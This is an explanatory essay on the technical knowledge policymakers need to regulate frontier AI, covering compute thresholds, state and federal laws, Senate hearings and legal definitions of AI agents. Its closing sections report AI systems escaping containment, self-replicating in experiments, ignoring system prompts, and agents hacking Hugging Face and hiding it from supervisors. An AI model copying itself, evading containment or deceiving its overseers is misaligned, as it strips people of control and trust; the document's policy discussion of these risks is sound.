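# How much technical understanding policymakers need to regulate frontier AI models

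## What frontier AI rules ask their authors to understand

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and government orders on frontier models, the most capable AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Most of it is recent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the European Union has its own rules, and a bill is pending in Congress.

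These rules depend on technical terms, and most of the policymakers who shape them (legislators, their aides and agency officials) are not engineers. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 applies to models trained using a quantity of computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating ...". Legislators don't need to know how to train a model to vote well on this threshold. But if they don't know what the number counts, or whether existing models fall above or below it, they cannot tell whether the law will cover the leading companies or nobody at all.

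### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers start with random weights and adjust them through training, rather than writing them by hand.

The first stage is pretraining. A program feeds the model a huge amount of text, and at each point the model predicts the next word or fragment of a word. The program compares the prediction with the text, then adjusts the weights very slightly to make the correct word more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and programming languages, because they all help it predict text. It does not yet follow instructions reliably.

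Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good replies to users' requests. It usually costs a small fraction of what pretraining cost, so lawmakers have to decide whether a fine-tuned model counts as a new model. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a threshold for this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have become a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, three-tenths of the bill's main figure.

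In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program. A person, another model or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers now spend heavily on this stage, so a definition that counted only the original training run would miss a growing share of the work. The computing total in SB 53 includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original run.

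After training, the weights stay fixed and the developer can run the model, which engineers call running inference. A single answer takes very little computation compared with training, but the amount can vary greatly because a developer can let the model work through a problem at length before answering, which often improves the answer. The SB 53 total excludes the computation used to serve customers.

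On its own, a model only produces outputs. It becomes an agent when a developer uses ordinary software to connect it to tools. The model produces a command, the software runs it in a web browser or on a computer, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This repeats until the task ends. The same weights can do far more with tools and several hours of inference than in a chat window.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission or safeguards, so these laws treat stolen weights as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill for national oversight of frontier developers, would require large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. To see why the bill covers internal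 use, a legislator has to understand that a model can act, and be dangerous, before it is released to customers.

### Operations and operations per second

The unit in a compute threshold is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, works on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation, while an integer operation works on whole numbers. A threshold that names both also covers the part of a model's arithmetic that chips can do in whole numbers. The figure 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

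That figure is a total number of operations, whereas chip makers advertise speed, in operations per second. The abbreviations are almost identical, with FLOPs for the total and FLOPS or FLOP/s for the speed. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak rate of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand such chips would need a million seconds, or about twelve days. In practice they would take closer to a month, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. If 10^26 were misread as a speed, the law would seem to cover only developers running a hundred billion of these chips at once, which no developer does.

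The wording of the statutes can confuse readers. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both refer to a "quantity of computing power", and "power" in ordinary English suggests a rate. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 explains FLOPs as "a measure of computational power". That slip did not affect the law itself, which counts operations rather than operations per second. The EU AI Act refers more clearly to the "cumulative amount of computation" that goes into training, as quoted in *Position*, a survey of the technical assumptions behind AI policy (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024).

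Exponents are also easy to misread. Each step up is a factor of ten, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's 10^26. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says that no current foundation model meets the California threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above the current generation. That would put the best models at roughly a thousandth of the threshold. This appears to be wrong. Public estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, and at least one model from early 2025 above it. A legislator who relied on this claim would conclude that California's law, SB 53, regulates no one.

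### Thresholds, evaluations and incident reports

Thresholds determine whom a rule covers. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the European Commission. The FRONTIER Act starts from 10^26 FLOP and adds financial tests, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model has some duties. More duties apply to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years, and the heaviest apply when those figures exceed $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. A developer can count compute before anyone knows what the finished model can do, but compute is a stand-in for danger, and calculating and adjusting it takes technical work. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's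 *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

Evaluation mandates set what a developer must test. The EU AI Act requires providers of the models it classes as a systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. American laws rely more on the developer's own plan. A large developer publishes a framework that sets out its risk thresholds and how it will assess models against them, and the law requires the developer to follow it. States differ on whether an outside auditor must check compliance. California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from SB 53 before it became law. Levi, Ridgway and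 colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit of compliance by an independent third party.

An audit of compliance checks whether a developer did what it promised in its framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The FRONTIER Act would therefore add a separate check for the largest developers. A licensed private body, called an independent verification organization (IVO), would assess whether their risk controls are adequate. Even an IVO would have to work with tests whose meaning is uncertain. Reuel and colleagues found in 2024 that evaluators lacked a clear way to assess capabilities comprehensively and reliably.

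Incident reporting rules set what a developer must disclose when something goes wrong, and how fast. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal proposals, lists deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would also set a 72-hour deadline, shortened to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Whether the bill would cover every such escape depends partly on the meaning of "loss of control",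 which it lists as a reportable event but does not define.

### Where the main instruments stand

California's SB 53 is the only one of the American instruments below that already binds developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version follows SB 53 closely. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but many of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The federal FRONTIER Act would largely displace all three state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. It was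 introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains no compute figure. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalized the framework for this in August without publishing it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

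| Instrument | What it covers | Status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Law since 2024; by its original timetable, duties for these models apply from August 2025 and fines from August 2026 | Reuel and colleagues for the threshold; Article 113 of the Act for the dates |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 | Orrick; Cooley |
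| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same ground as SB 53 | Amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models, with most duties on developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Law since 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Greenberg Traurig |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models that the NSA director designates; developers take part voluntarily | In force since 2 June 2026; framework unpublished as of mid-October | White House; Conner |
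| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Models above 10^26 operations, with three tiers of developer | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee at last record | LegiScan |

### Who needs to know, and how well

These rules assign technical decisions to different people, which changes who needs technical knowledge but doesn't remove the need for it. An early version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power and kept the decision for themselves, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They will have to judge the recommendations that the state's technology department reports each year. The FRONTIER Act would instead let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds, but not lower them.

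Reuel and colleagues divide the work that needs expertise into informing priorities, turning policies into workable criteria, and enforcing them. These tasks match the three kinds of policymaker fairly well. A legislator chooses between priorities and votes, usually with little time for any one bill. An aide meets the experts, negotiates the wording and tells the legislator what the bill would do. An agency official writes the detailed regulations, reads what developers send in and decides whether they have complied. That official may work at an agency with no history in AI. New York has put its Department of Financial Services in charge of its law, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Illinois has given incident reporting to its emergency management agency.

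Congressional aides do much of the work of sorting good advice from bad, and their part is the easiest to overlook. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act allowed 15 days for incident reports and did not cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The bill allows 72 hours and does cover it. Representative Scott Peters credited the improvements to "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates," which someone had to sort through.

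Depth of knowledge varies separately from role. Some people know enough to ask the right question and no more. Judging an answer takes more, because the answer may be confident, fluent and wrong, like the Brookings sentence about orders of magnitude. Doing the work oneself takes more again. For a compute threshold, the combinations look like this:

| | Can ask the right question | Can judge an answer | Can do the work |
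|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Asks which existing models the number would cover | Notices when a witness's claim is out by a factor of a thousand | Estimates a model's training compute |
| Aide | Asks whether later fine-tuning counts toward the total | Sees which models each of two rival wordings would leave out | Drafts a definition that engineers can apply |
| Agency official | Asks what records would support a developer's figure | Tells a sound estimate from a careless one | Recalculates the figure from those records |

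Few legislators will need the material in the right-hand column, but agency officials may be unable to avoid it, and it is hard even for specialists. Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed to verify whether a developer is training a large model, so an official has to rely on whatever records the developer hands over.

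## What legislative hearings show about lawmakers' understanding

Legislators who vote on a technical rule should at least be able to ask the right questions about it, and committee hearings are where they ask them in public. Members take turns questioning witnesses, usually for about five minutes each, and the committee later publishes a transcript. These transcripts can reveal technical misunderstanding, but they need careful reading because a senator who repeats a mistaken claim may believe it, may have taken it from an aide's notes, or may simply find it useful.

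### Three beliefs in the Senate's AI hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In 15 hours of testimony, 21 witnesses discussed subjects ranging from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, such as the technology industry, universities or the media, and grouped passages expressing general ideas about AI into themes. Three beliefs were common among both industry witnesses and senators: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with the country's values and interests. Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

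Leach mainly criticizes senators for repeating the industry's hopes about AI's benefits without the caveats. At the first hearing, in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI tools might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed "curing cancer" among the "enormously productive uses" of AI without that caveat. A senator who mistakes a hope for an existing product will overestimate how much the public would lose today under a strict rule.

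Leach's other examples are weaker. Senator Dick Durbin hedged when he said at the first hearing that drug companies "could use the technology" to find new treatments. He also said that AI could turn a sketch of a website on a napkin into working code, and OpenAI had demonstrated nearly the same thing two months earlier. The largest claim about benefits came from a professor, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, rather than a company. He put the cash value of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the entire US stock market and notes that Russell didn't explain the estimate at the hearing.

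At the first hearing, Senator Cory Booker said that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, used the same image at the third, and said that people could send AI software anywhere in the world "at the press of a button". The image fits published models, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has released the weights. But training the next frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, and a government can find and regulate a project of that size. Compute thresholds depend on this, so a legislator who applied the genie image to future models too would conclude that thresholds are pointless.

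Blumenthal said at the second hearing that he didn't think a pause in AI development was "going to happen", because companies were in a "gold rush". Leach takes this to mean that Blumenthal thought legislation to slow AI was impossible. The remark reads more like a political forecast, and Blumenthal still proposed strict rules. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required developers of advanced models to get a license.

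### How far the industry shaped these beliefs

Leach argues that the industry supplied these beliefs and that senators adopted them, but the evidence is thin. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts their share at "ten of sixteen participants", but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. Leach labels eight of them as technology industry only. Including three more with mixed labels brings the total to eleven, about half. Two of those three are Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, academics with industry ties, and neither was there to defend the big developers. Marcus is a persistent critic of their models, and Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful ones.

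The timing is a problem too. Booker used the genie image two hearings before Dally did, so he can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Leach also writes that senators adopted AI nationalism after industry witnesses had laid it out. But Senator Chris Coons raised concerns at the first hearing about Chinese AI that would reinforce "the core values of the Chinese Communist Party", while Rijul Gupta, head of the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, didn't warn senators against copying China's regulations until the fifth. The transcripts can't show who persuaded whom, because senators may have heard such ideas from companies in private, read them in the newspapers, or come up with them on their own.

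Leach coded the testimony alone, so no second reader checked whether the passages fit the themes. Leach also looked from the start for beliefs that rested on the industry's view of the public interest, which made finding them more likely. The paper illustrates each belief with quotations but does not count how many senators expressed it or argued against it. The findings cover a single subcommittee in a period when Democrats controlled the Senate.

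Some of Leach's own premises are also contested. Leach writes that AI models copy and predict but never learn, however large they become. Developers begin training a model by having it predict text, but this doesn't limit the model to copying, and models have since produced original mathematical proofs. The premise affects who looks misinformed, because a coder who is sure the technology will never live up to its promise will count a senator's optimism as a misunderstanding, while another might count it as a reasonable bet.

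Later laws are a better test of the industry's influence than shared phrases. At the first hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and "not regulating the technology itself". California, New York and Illinois instead wrote laws that cover developers because of the models they train. Altman had more success, at least in the states. He asked senators not to hold back smaller companies and researchers, and California and Illinois put the heaviest duties on developers with revenue over $500 million. Leach reads Altman's request as an appeal to the American dream from a company with little interest in protecting small rivals. Leach may be right, but putting the heaviest duties on large developers is also sensible in a law on frontier models, since few small companies can afford to train one.

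### Senator Murphy on chemistry

In March 2023, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut claimed on Twitter, rather than in a hearing, that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry." He added that nobody had programmed it to do so, that it "decided to teach itself," and that it then shared its knowledge with anyone who asked.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that his description was "dangerously misinformed" and that "Every sentence is incorrect." In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023), she wrote that ChatGPT contains no agent that decides to do anything. Its developers designed it to build a statistical model of the text in its training data, which includes a lot of text about chemistry.

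Mitchell is right that the model did not decide to learn chemistry, but she judges Murphy's statement as a whole too harshly. Nobody wrote rules of chemistry into the model. It acquired the ability because knowing chemistry helps it predict text about chemistry, and a developer can find out how far such an ability goes only by testing the finished model. That is a good argument for requiring evaluations, and Murphy came close to making it. But the false claim that the model chose its own abilities could lead a legislator to look for a way to restrain the model's intentions, when the people a law can bind are the developers who choose the data, the training and the tests.

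Murphy answered that he knew AI doesn't learn like a human and was "using shorthand". He accused his critics of trying "to bully policymakers away from regulating new technology" by ridiculing their vocabulary. Mitchell found this strange, since she and many of the other critics wanted the same transparency from technology companies that Murphy did. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House on AI policy, told VentureBeat that Murphy seemed genuinely concerned but had fallen for a campaign of fear about machine intelligence. He thought the campaign drew attention away from existing harms, such as automated systems that led to audits of Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white taxpayers.

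The mistake does not seem to have made any legal text worse. In October 2025 Murphy was among the first cosponsors of the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors away from AI companions (Sen. Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). The bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress, defines a chatbot partly as software whose responses are "not fully predetermined by the developer or operator". That description is accurate and does not assume that a model decides things or teaches itself. The Record reports that critics see a different weakness in the bill, which is that its language is broad enough to stop children from using chatbots for homework help or customer service. The Senate Judiciary Committee still approved it unanimously.

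### Senator Blackburn on a false accusation

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had a firmer basis for her complaint against Google in 2025. When someone asked one of the company's models whether she had been accused of rape, it answered yes, although no such accusation exists. She argued at a hearing, and then in a newspaper article, that Google's AI systems had defamed her and showed political bias, and that the company should shut them down. In *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, Castro (2025) accepts that the answer was false and that any public figure would be right to be angry about it, but disputes her conclusion.

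To show political bias, a tester would have to ask a model the same question about many politicians from both parties and compare the error rates. A false answer alone is not evidence of bias. A model can generate a false accusation because the words fit the pattern of the question, even if no one at the company intended it.

Google also couldn't have fully met Blackburn's demand to shut down the model, Gemma, because it had published the weights for other developers to download. It could remove Gemma from its own website but couldn't switch off the copies that others held. No legal wording depended on this when Blackburn was addressing a company, but it would matter a great deal in a bill. California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, addressed the problem by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls.

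### Members who know the subject

Leach's hearings leave out some of the members of Congress with the most technical training, because those members sit in the House. Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Representative Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Representative Don Beyer enrolled in a master's program in machine learning while in office.

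The FRONTIER Act is better evidence of what such members understand than anything Murphy or Blackburn said in public. Someone who thought of AI as just a chatbot would probably not have included the bill's rules on internal use and on models that deceive their developers. But the bill leaves "loss of control" undefined. A degree in AI helps a member recognize a risk, but writing a rule about it that an agency can enforce also takes legal skill.

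Members without this training have also raised more precise questions than the remarks of 2023 might suggest. At a roundtable in 2026, according to an account from Rep. Min's office, Representative James Walkinshaw worried that federal workers might be using chatbots to handle sensitive government data. Representative John McGuire was concerned that an AI system could keep US forces from taking lethal action because the model had concluded that it would be immoral. McGuire's concern has a real basis, because developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a model sold to the military will still refuse them unless the developers change that training. The government could address both worries in a contract or a rule for its own staff. These remarks concern how agencies use the technology rather than whether a chatbot has a will of its own, though a few remarks at one meeting don't show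 that Congress as a whole has improved.

### What surveys of officials measure

Officials can answer survey questions without an audience. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The respondents held county, municipal and township offices, so none of them wrote state or federal law. The researchers argue that local officials' views still matter because local policy can influence policy at higher levels of government, as when Seattle's AI guidelines influenced Washington state law.

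Between a fifth and a quarter of respondents chose "don't know" on several questions about AI's effects from 2025 to 2050:

| Effect of AI on | Share answering "don't know" |
|---|---|
| International conflicts | 26% |
| The probability of war between great powers | 24% |
| The US economy | 22% |
| Bias and discrimination in the local community | 21% |
| Inequality in the local community | 20% |

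These answers are a poor measure of technical knowledge. Nobody knows whether AI will make a war between great powers more likely by 2050, so "don't know" may well be the best answer. An official who answers confidently could understand less about AI than one who declines to guess.

When asked whether they would feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their current position, 52% of respondents said no and 30% said yes. Most (57%) also thought their local government was unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to prepare.

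Despite their lack of confidence, they increasingly favored regulation. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Across the two waves, 72% favored regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. An official can support that aim without knowing how to test a system for safety, and most of the technical difficulty is in the testing. Majority support for regulation therefore doesn't show that officials could write or enforce a law.

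Hatz and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask where policymakers feel least informed, for example on technical aspects of AI or on its economic effects. The answers would help in planning training, but they would still record how informed officials feel, which can differ from what they know. Murphy, for example, was confident enough in his claim about chemistry to share it with more than a million followers. Measuring knowledge would require questions with right answers, such as whether 10^26 operations is a total or a speed, or whether a developer can withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

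### The AI tools that congressional staff can use

Policymakers can also learn about AI by using it, and most of Congress now has permission to do so. In March 2026 a Senate administrator approved three chatbots for official work: Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Every Senate employee can get Copilot Chat and a free license for one of the other two, according to the memo reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use in the Senate*. The memo omits Anthropic's Claude without explanation. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* cites the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernizing Congress, as saying that House aides may use all four.

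The kind of AI tool people use affects what they learn about AI. According to the memo, Copilot Chat works with what a user puts into the prompt and does not search Senate drives or email on its own. It mostly drafts, summarizes and answers questions. Frontier AI laws are largely about what models can do as agents, so an aide who knows AI only as a drafting assistant may find it hard to see why a bill should mention loss of control.

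Some aides use chatbots for much more than drafting. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes a Republican aide who exported years of contacts and text messages to a personal Claude account and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. Claude updates the database after each conversation and runs his office's communications budget. He has used something much closer to an agent than a drafting tool, though he admits he doesn't know all the rules on using it. Most staff the newspaper interviewed said they didn't know the rules either. House rules forbid staff to enter constituents' information into a chatbot or to let one finalize legislation.

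Members also use AI tools themselves. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives. He compared it to talking to an expert, but added, "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct." That caution is sound, but it won't help him understand what a compute threshold measures or judge whether a developer's safety tests were any good. People who use a model regularly probably learn how it ordinarily behaves, whereas frontier laws are mostly about rare and extreme cases.

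### What a question reveals about the person who asks it

Members of Congress use hearings for more than gathering information. Blumenthal opened the first of the hearings that Leach studied by playing a recording about what happens "when technology outpaces regulation". The voice was an AI clone of his own, and ChatGPT had written the words. The recording was theatrical, but it also explained voice cloning effectively to anyone watching. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records it as the senator's introductory remarks. A transcript alone could therefore mislead a reader about who was speaking, and even more easily about what the senator understood.

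Members also ask questions they already know the answers to, because they want a company's chief executive to commit to a position in public. These questions can sound naive in a transcript. "Could your model help someone build a weapon?" is a poor way to learn about a model's abilities, but a senator can quote a clear yes or no when the bill comes up for a vote. A member with a strong view on regulation may also repeat a dubious claim because it supports that view, and a correction from an expert won't change the member's vote.

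Good questions are no more reliable as evidence of understanding, since members often read out what their aides have written. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest possible witnesses and help draft members' questions. A precise question about fine-tuning could therefore reflect a senator's own understanding, an aide's, or the output of a chatbot.

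Follow-up questions show more about a lawmaker's understanding than prepared ones, because nobody can script them fully. If a witness says a model is safe because it passed its tests, a member who understands evaluations will ask who ran the tests and how hard they tried to make the model fail, while a member who was only reading from a script will usually move on.

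## Technical errors in legal definitions

Senator Murphy's tweet about ChatGPT and chemistry had no legal force, but a similar mistake in a law's definitions can determine which companies have to comply. The effect lasts until legislators amend the law or a court interprets it more sensibly.

### Four kinds of drafting problem

Some loose wording irritates engineers but doesn't change how a law applies. SB 53, for example, refers to a "quantity of computing power", but a developer and a judge would both count operations and arrive at the same total.

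A legal definition can be too broad. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw any AI system that shows any of six warning traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that leading models already have some of these traits.

A definition can also cover too little. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) gives the example of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data and reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several AI agents. A rule using that definition would not cover an agent working alone, even one with access to a company's bank account.

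The most serious problem is a duty nobody can carry out. California's vetoed SB 1047 at first seemed to require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, including copies other people had downloaded. Developers could have complied only by keeping the weights private, so the duty would in effect have banned open release without saying so.

Overbroad wording is the easiest error to catch before a vote, because the companies it covers by accident will hire lawyers to complain. Companies that a definition leaves out have no reason to speak up, so it may take an independent engineer to notice that the definition is too narrow.

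### Misunderstanding or compromise

A definition that looks wrong to an engineer may be a concession made to win votes. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue over $500 million, although lower revenue doesn't make a developer's model any safer. Legislators knew this and accepted a gap in coverage to spare smaller companies.

The best evidence that a gap in a definition is a compromise rather than an error is an admission in the text. SB 53's findings state that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks, so its drafters knew that their compute threshold could exclude dangerous models. Earlier drafts can also help distinguish compromises from errors. If a sponsor rewrites a clause soon after engineers object, and the change doesn't affect anyone's interests, the sponsor had probably missed the problem. Someone probably wants a clause that stays in the bill after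 several rounds of the same objection.

A quicker test is to ask the sponsor's aide how the clause would affect a specific model. An aide who understands the wording will explain the effect and defend it, while one who doesn't will often say the sponsor never meant to cover that model. In that case, the wording needs to change.

It isn't always clear whether a missing definition is a mistake. The FRONTIER Act leaves "loss of control" undefined, which could be an oversight or a compromise between two sides that couldn't agree on what the phrase meant.

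### Eleven definitions of AI agents

Osmond, a law researcher in London, and Jego, an engineering researcher in Paris, looked for such errors in eleven documents that describe AI agents. They first read the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI, to establish what the companies agree on about how agents work. They then checked each document against that account and sorted the errors into four categories:

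| Category | Wording that Osmond and Jego criticize | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | New South Wales guidance: agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide" | A model predicts text, and regulators should look at the permissions its developer sets |
| Architectural conflation | European Commission report: agentic AI is "a multi-agent system" | A single model that uses tools in a loop is already an agent |
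| Levels of autonomy | EU AI Act: "varying levels of autonomy" | Autonomy comes from a change in design, when a developer puts a model in a loop with tools, and has no levels |
| Learning and memory | Bank of Singapore: performance improves "through memory and learning" | The weights stay fixed, while other software saves text and adds it to later prompts |

The objection to "multi-agent" definitions is correct and matters most, because accepting it would change which systems a rule covers. The objection to levels of autonomy is overstated, because once a model runs in a loop, its autonomy varies by degree. A developer can require human approval for every command, only for payments, or for nothing.

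Osmond and Jego are right that saving text to an agent's memory leaves its weights unchanged, but wrong to conclude that "the system has not changed at all". For a regulator, the saved text is part of the system. An agent with six months of notes may behave quite differently from the one an auditor tested.

Osmond and Jego take their most useful example from the G7's guiding principles, which single out "the most advanced foundation models". They argue that a huge model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can write to a database. They are right about direct action, because only the second model can delete a customer's records.

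Laws may still need to account for how advanced a model is. With the same tools, a stronger model can finish long tasks, including dangerous ones, that a weaker model can't. A competent programmer can also turn a text-only model into an agent in an afternoon. A legislator worried about deleted records should regulate permissions, while one worried about cyberattacks on a power grid also needs to regulate the most capable models.

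The survey is less informative about law than its title suggests. Of the eleven documents, only the EU AI Act is legally binding, and it doesn't define agents. Most of the rest are guidance, but one is a working paper by two scholars and another is a bank's press release. Osmond and Jego also rely on law firms' summaries of the G7 principles and of a report by Britain's data protection regulator.

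The paper blames the errors mainly on drafting without engineers, but gives no evidence about who drafted each document. One of the bodies it criticizes, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a US agency that employs many computer scientists, so a lack of technical staff is unlikely to explain NIST's use of "levels of autonomy".

### Whether agents can copy themselves or exceed their instructions

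The G7's code of conduct warns of models that are "self-replicating". Osmond and Jego object that a model "cannot mechanically self-replicate" and can only write code that might copy files if a poorly isolated computer runs it. This is literally true, since a model only produces outputs. But by the same standard an agent can't delete a database record, and Osmond and Jego count database access as a mark of agency.

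In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai connected two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to software that ran their commands, and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's model started a working copy of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The conditions were easy because the models had access to their own weights and nobody tried to stop them.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, broke self-replication into smaller steps. The best models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of a weakly protected system, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. Models have improved a lot since, so these results are best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

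The G7's phrase therefore describes something real, but Osmond and Jego's correction still helps drafters see what to regulate. An agent can copy itself only if it has access to its weights and enough computers to run them, and a law can require developers to control access to both.

Their second claim is that an agent's purpose is "strictly bound" by its tools and its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's request. Ordinary software enforces permissions on tools, so an agent without a password can't open a database unless it finds a security flaw. But a system prompt is only text, which the model may or may not follow.

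*Prompt Governance* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions. Some papers report that explicit instructions make unsafe answers less common. Others report that models ignore values stated in the prompt or resolve conflicts between instructions in ways the developer didn't intend. The review shows that researchers disagree about how reliable prompts are. It can't establish how often current models fail to follow them, because it collected researchers' claims without testing any models and its search ended in 2025.

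According to Neumann and colleagues, a US executive order against "woke AI" in government and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both treat system prompts as something officials can govern. A rule that covered only the prompt would be too narrow, because a developer could write a faultless prompt for a model that doesn't follow it.

Permissions can fail too. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. The agents tried to hide this and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions.

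Osmond and Jego would presumably reply that the developer had failed to isolate the agents, since their claim makes an exception for inadequate access controls. With that exception, no escape could count against the claim. It becomes a reasonable principle about whom to blame, but a legislator can't use it to judge how often agents escape. A legislator who took it as a statement of fact would see little point in making developers report escapes.

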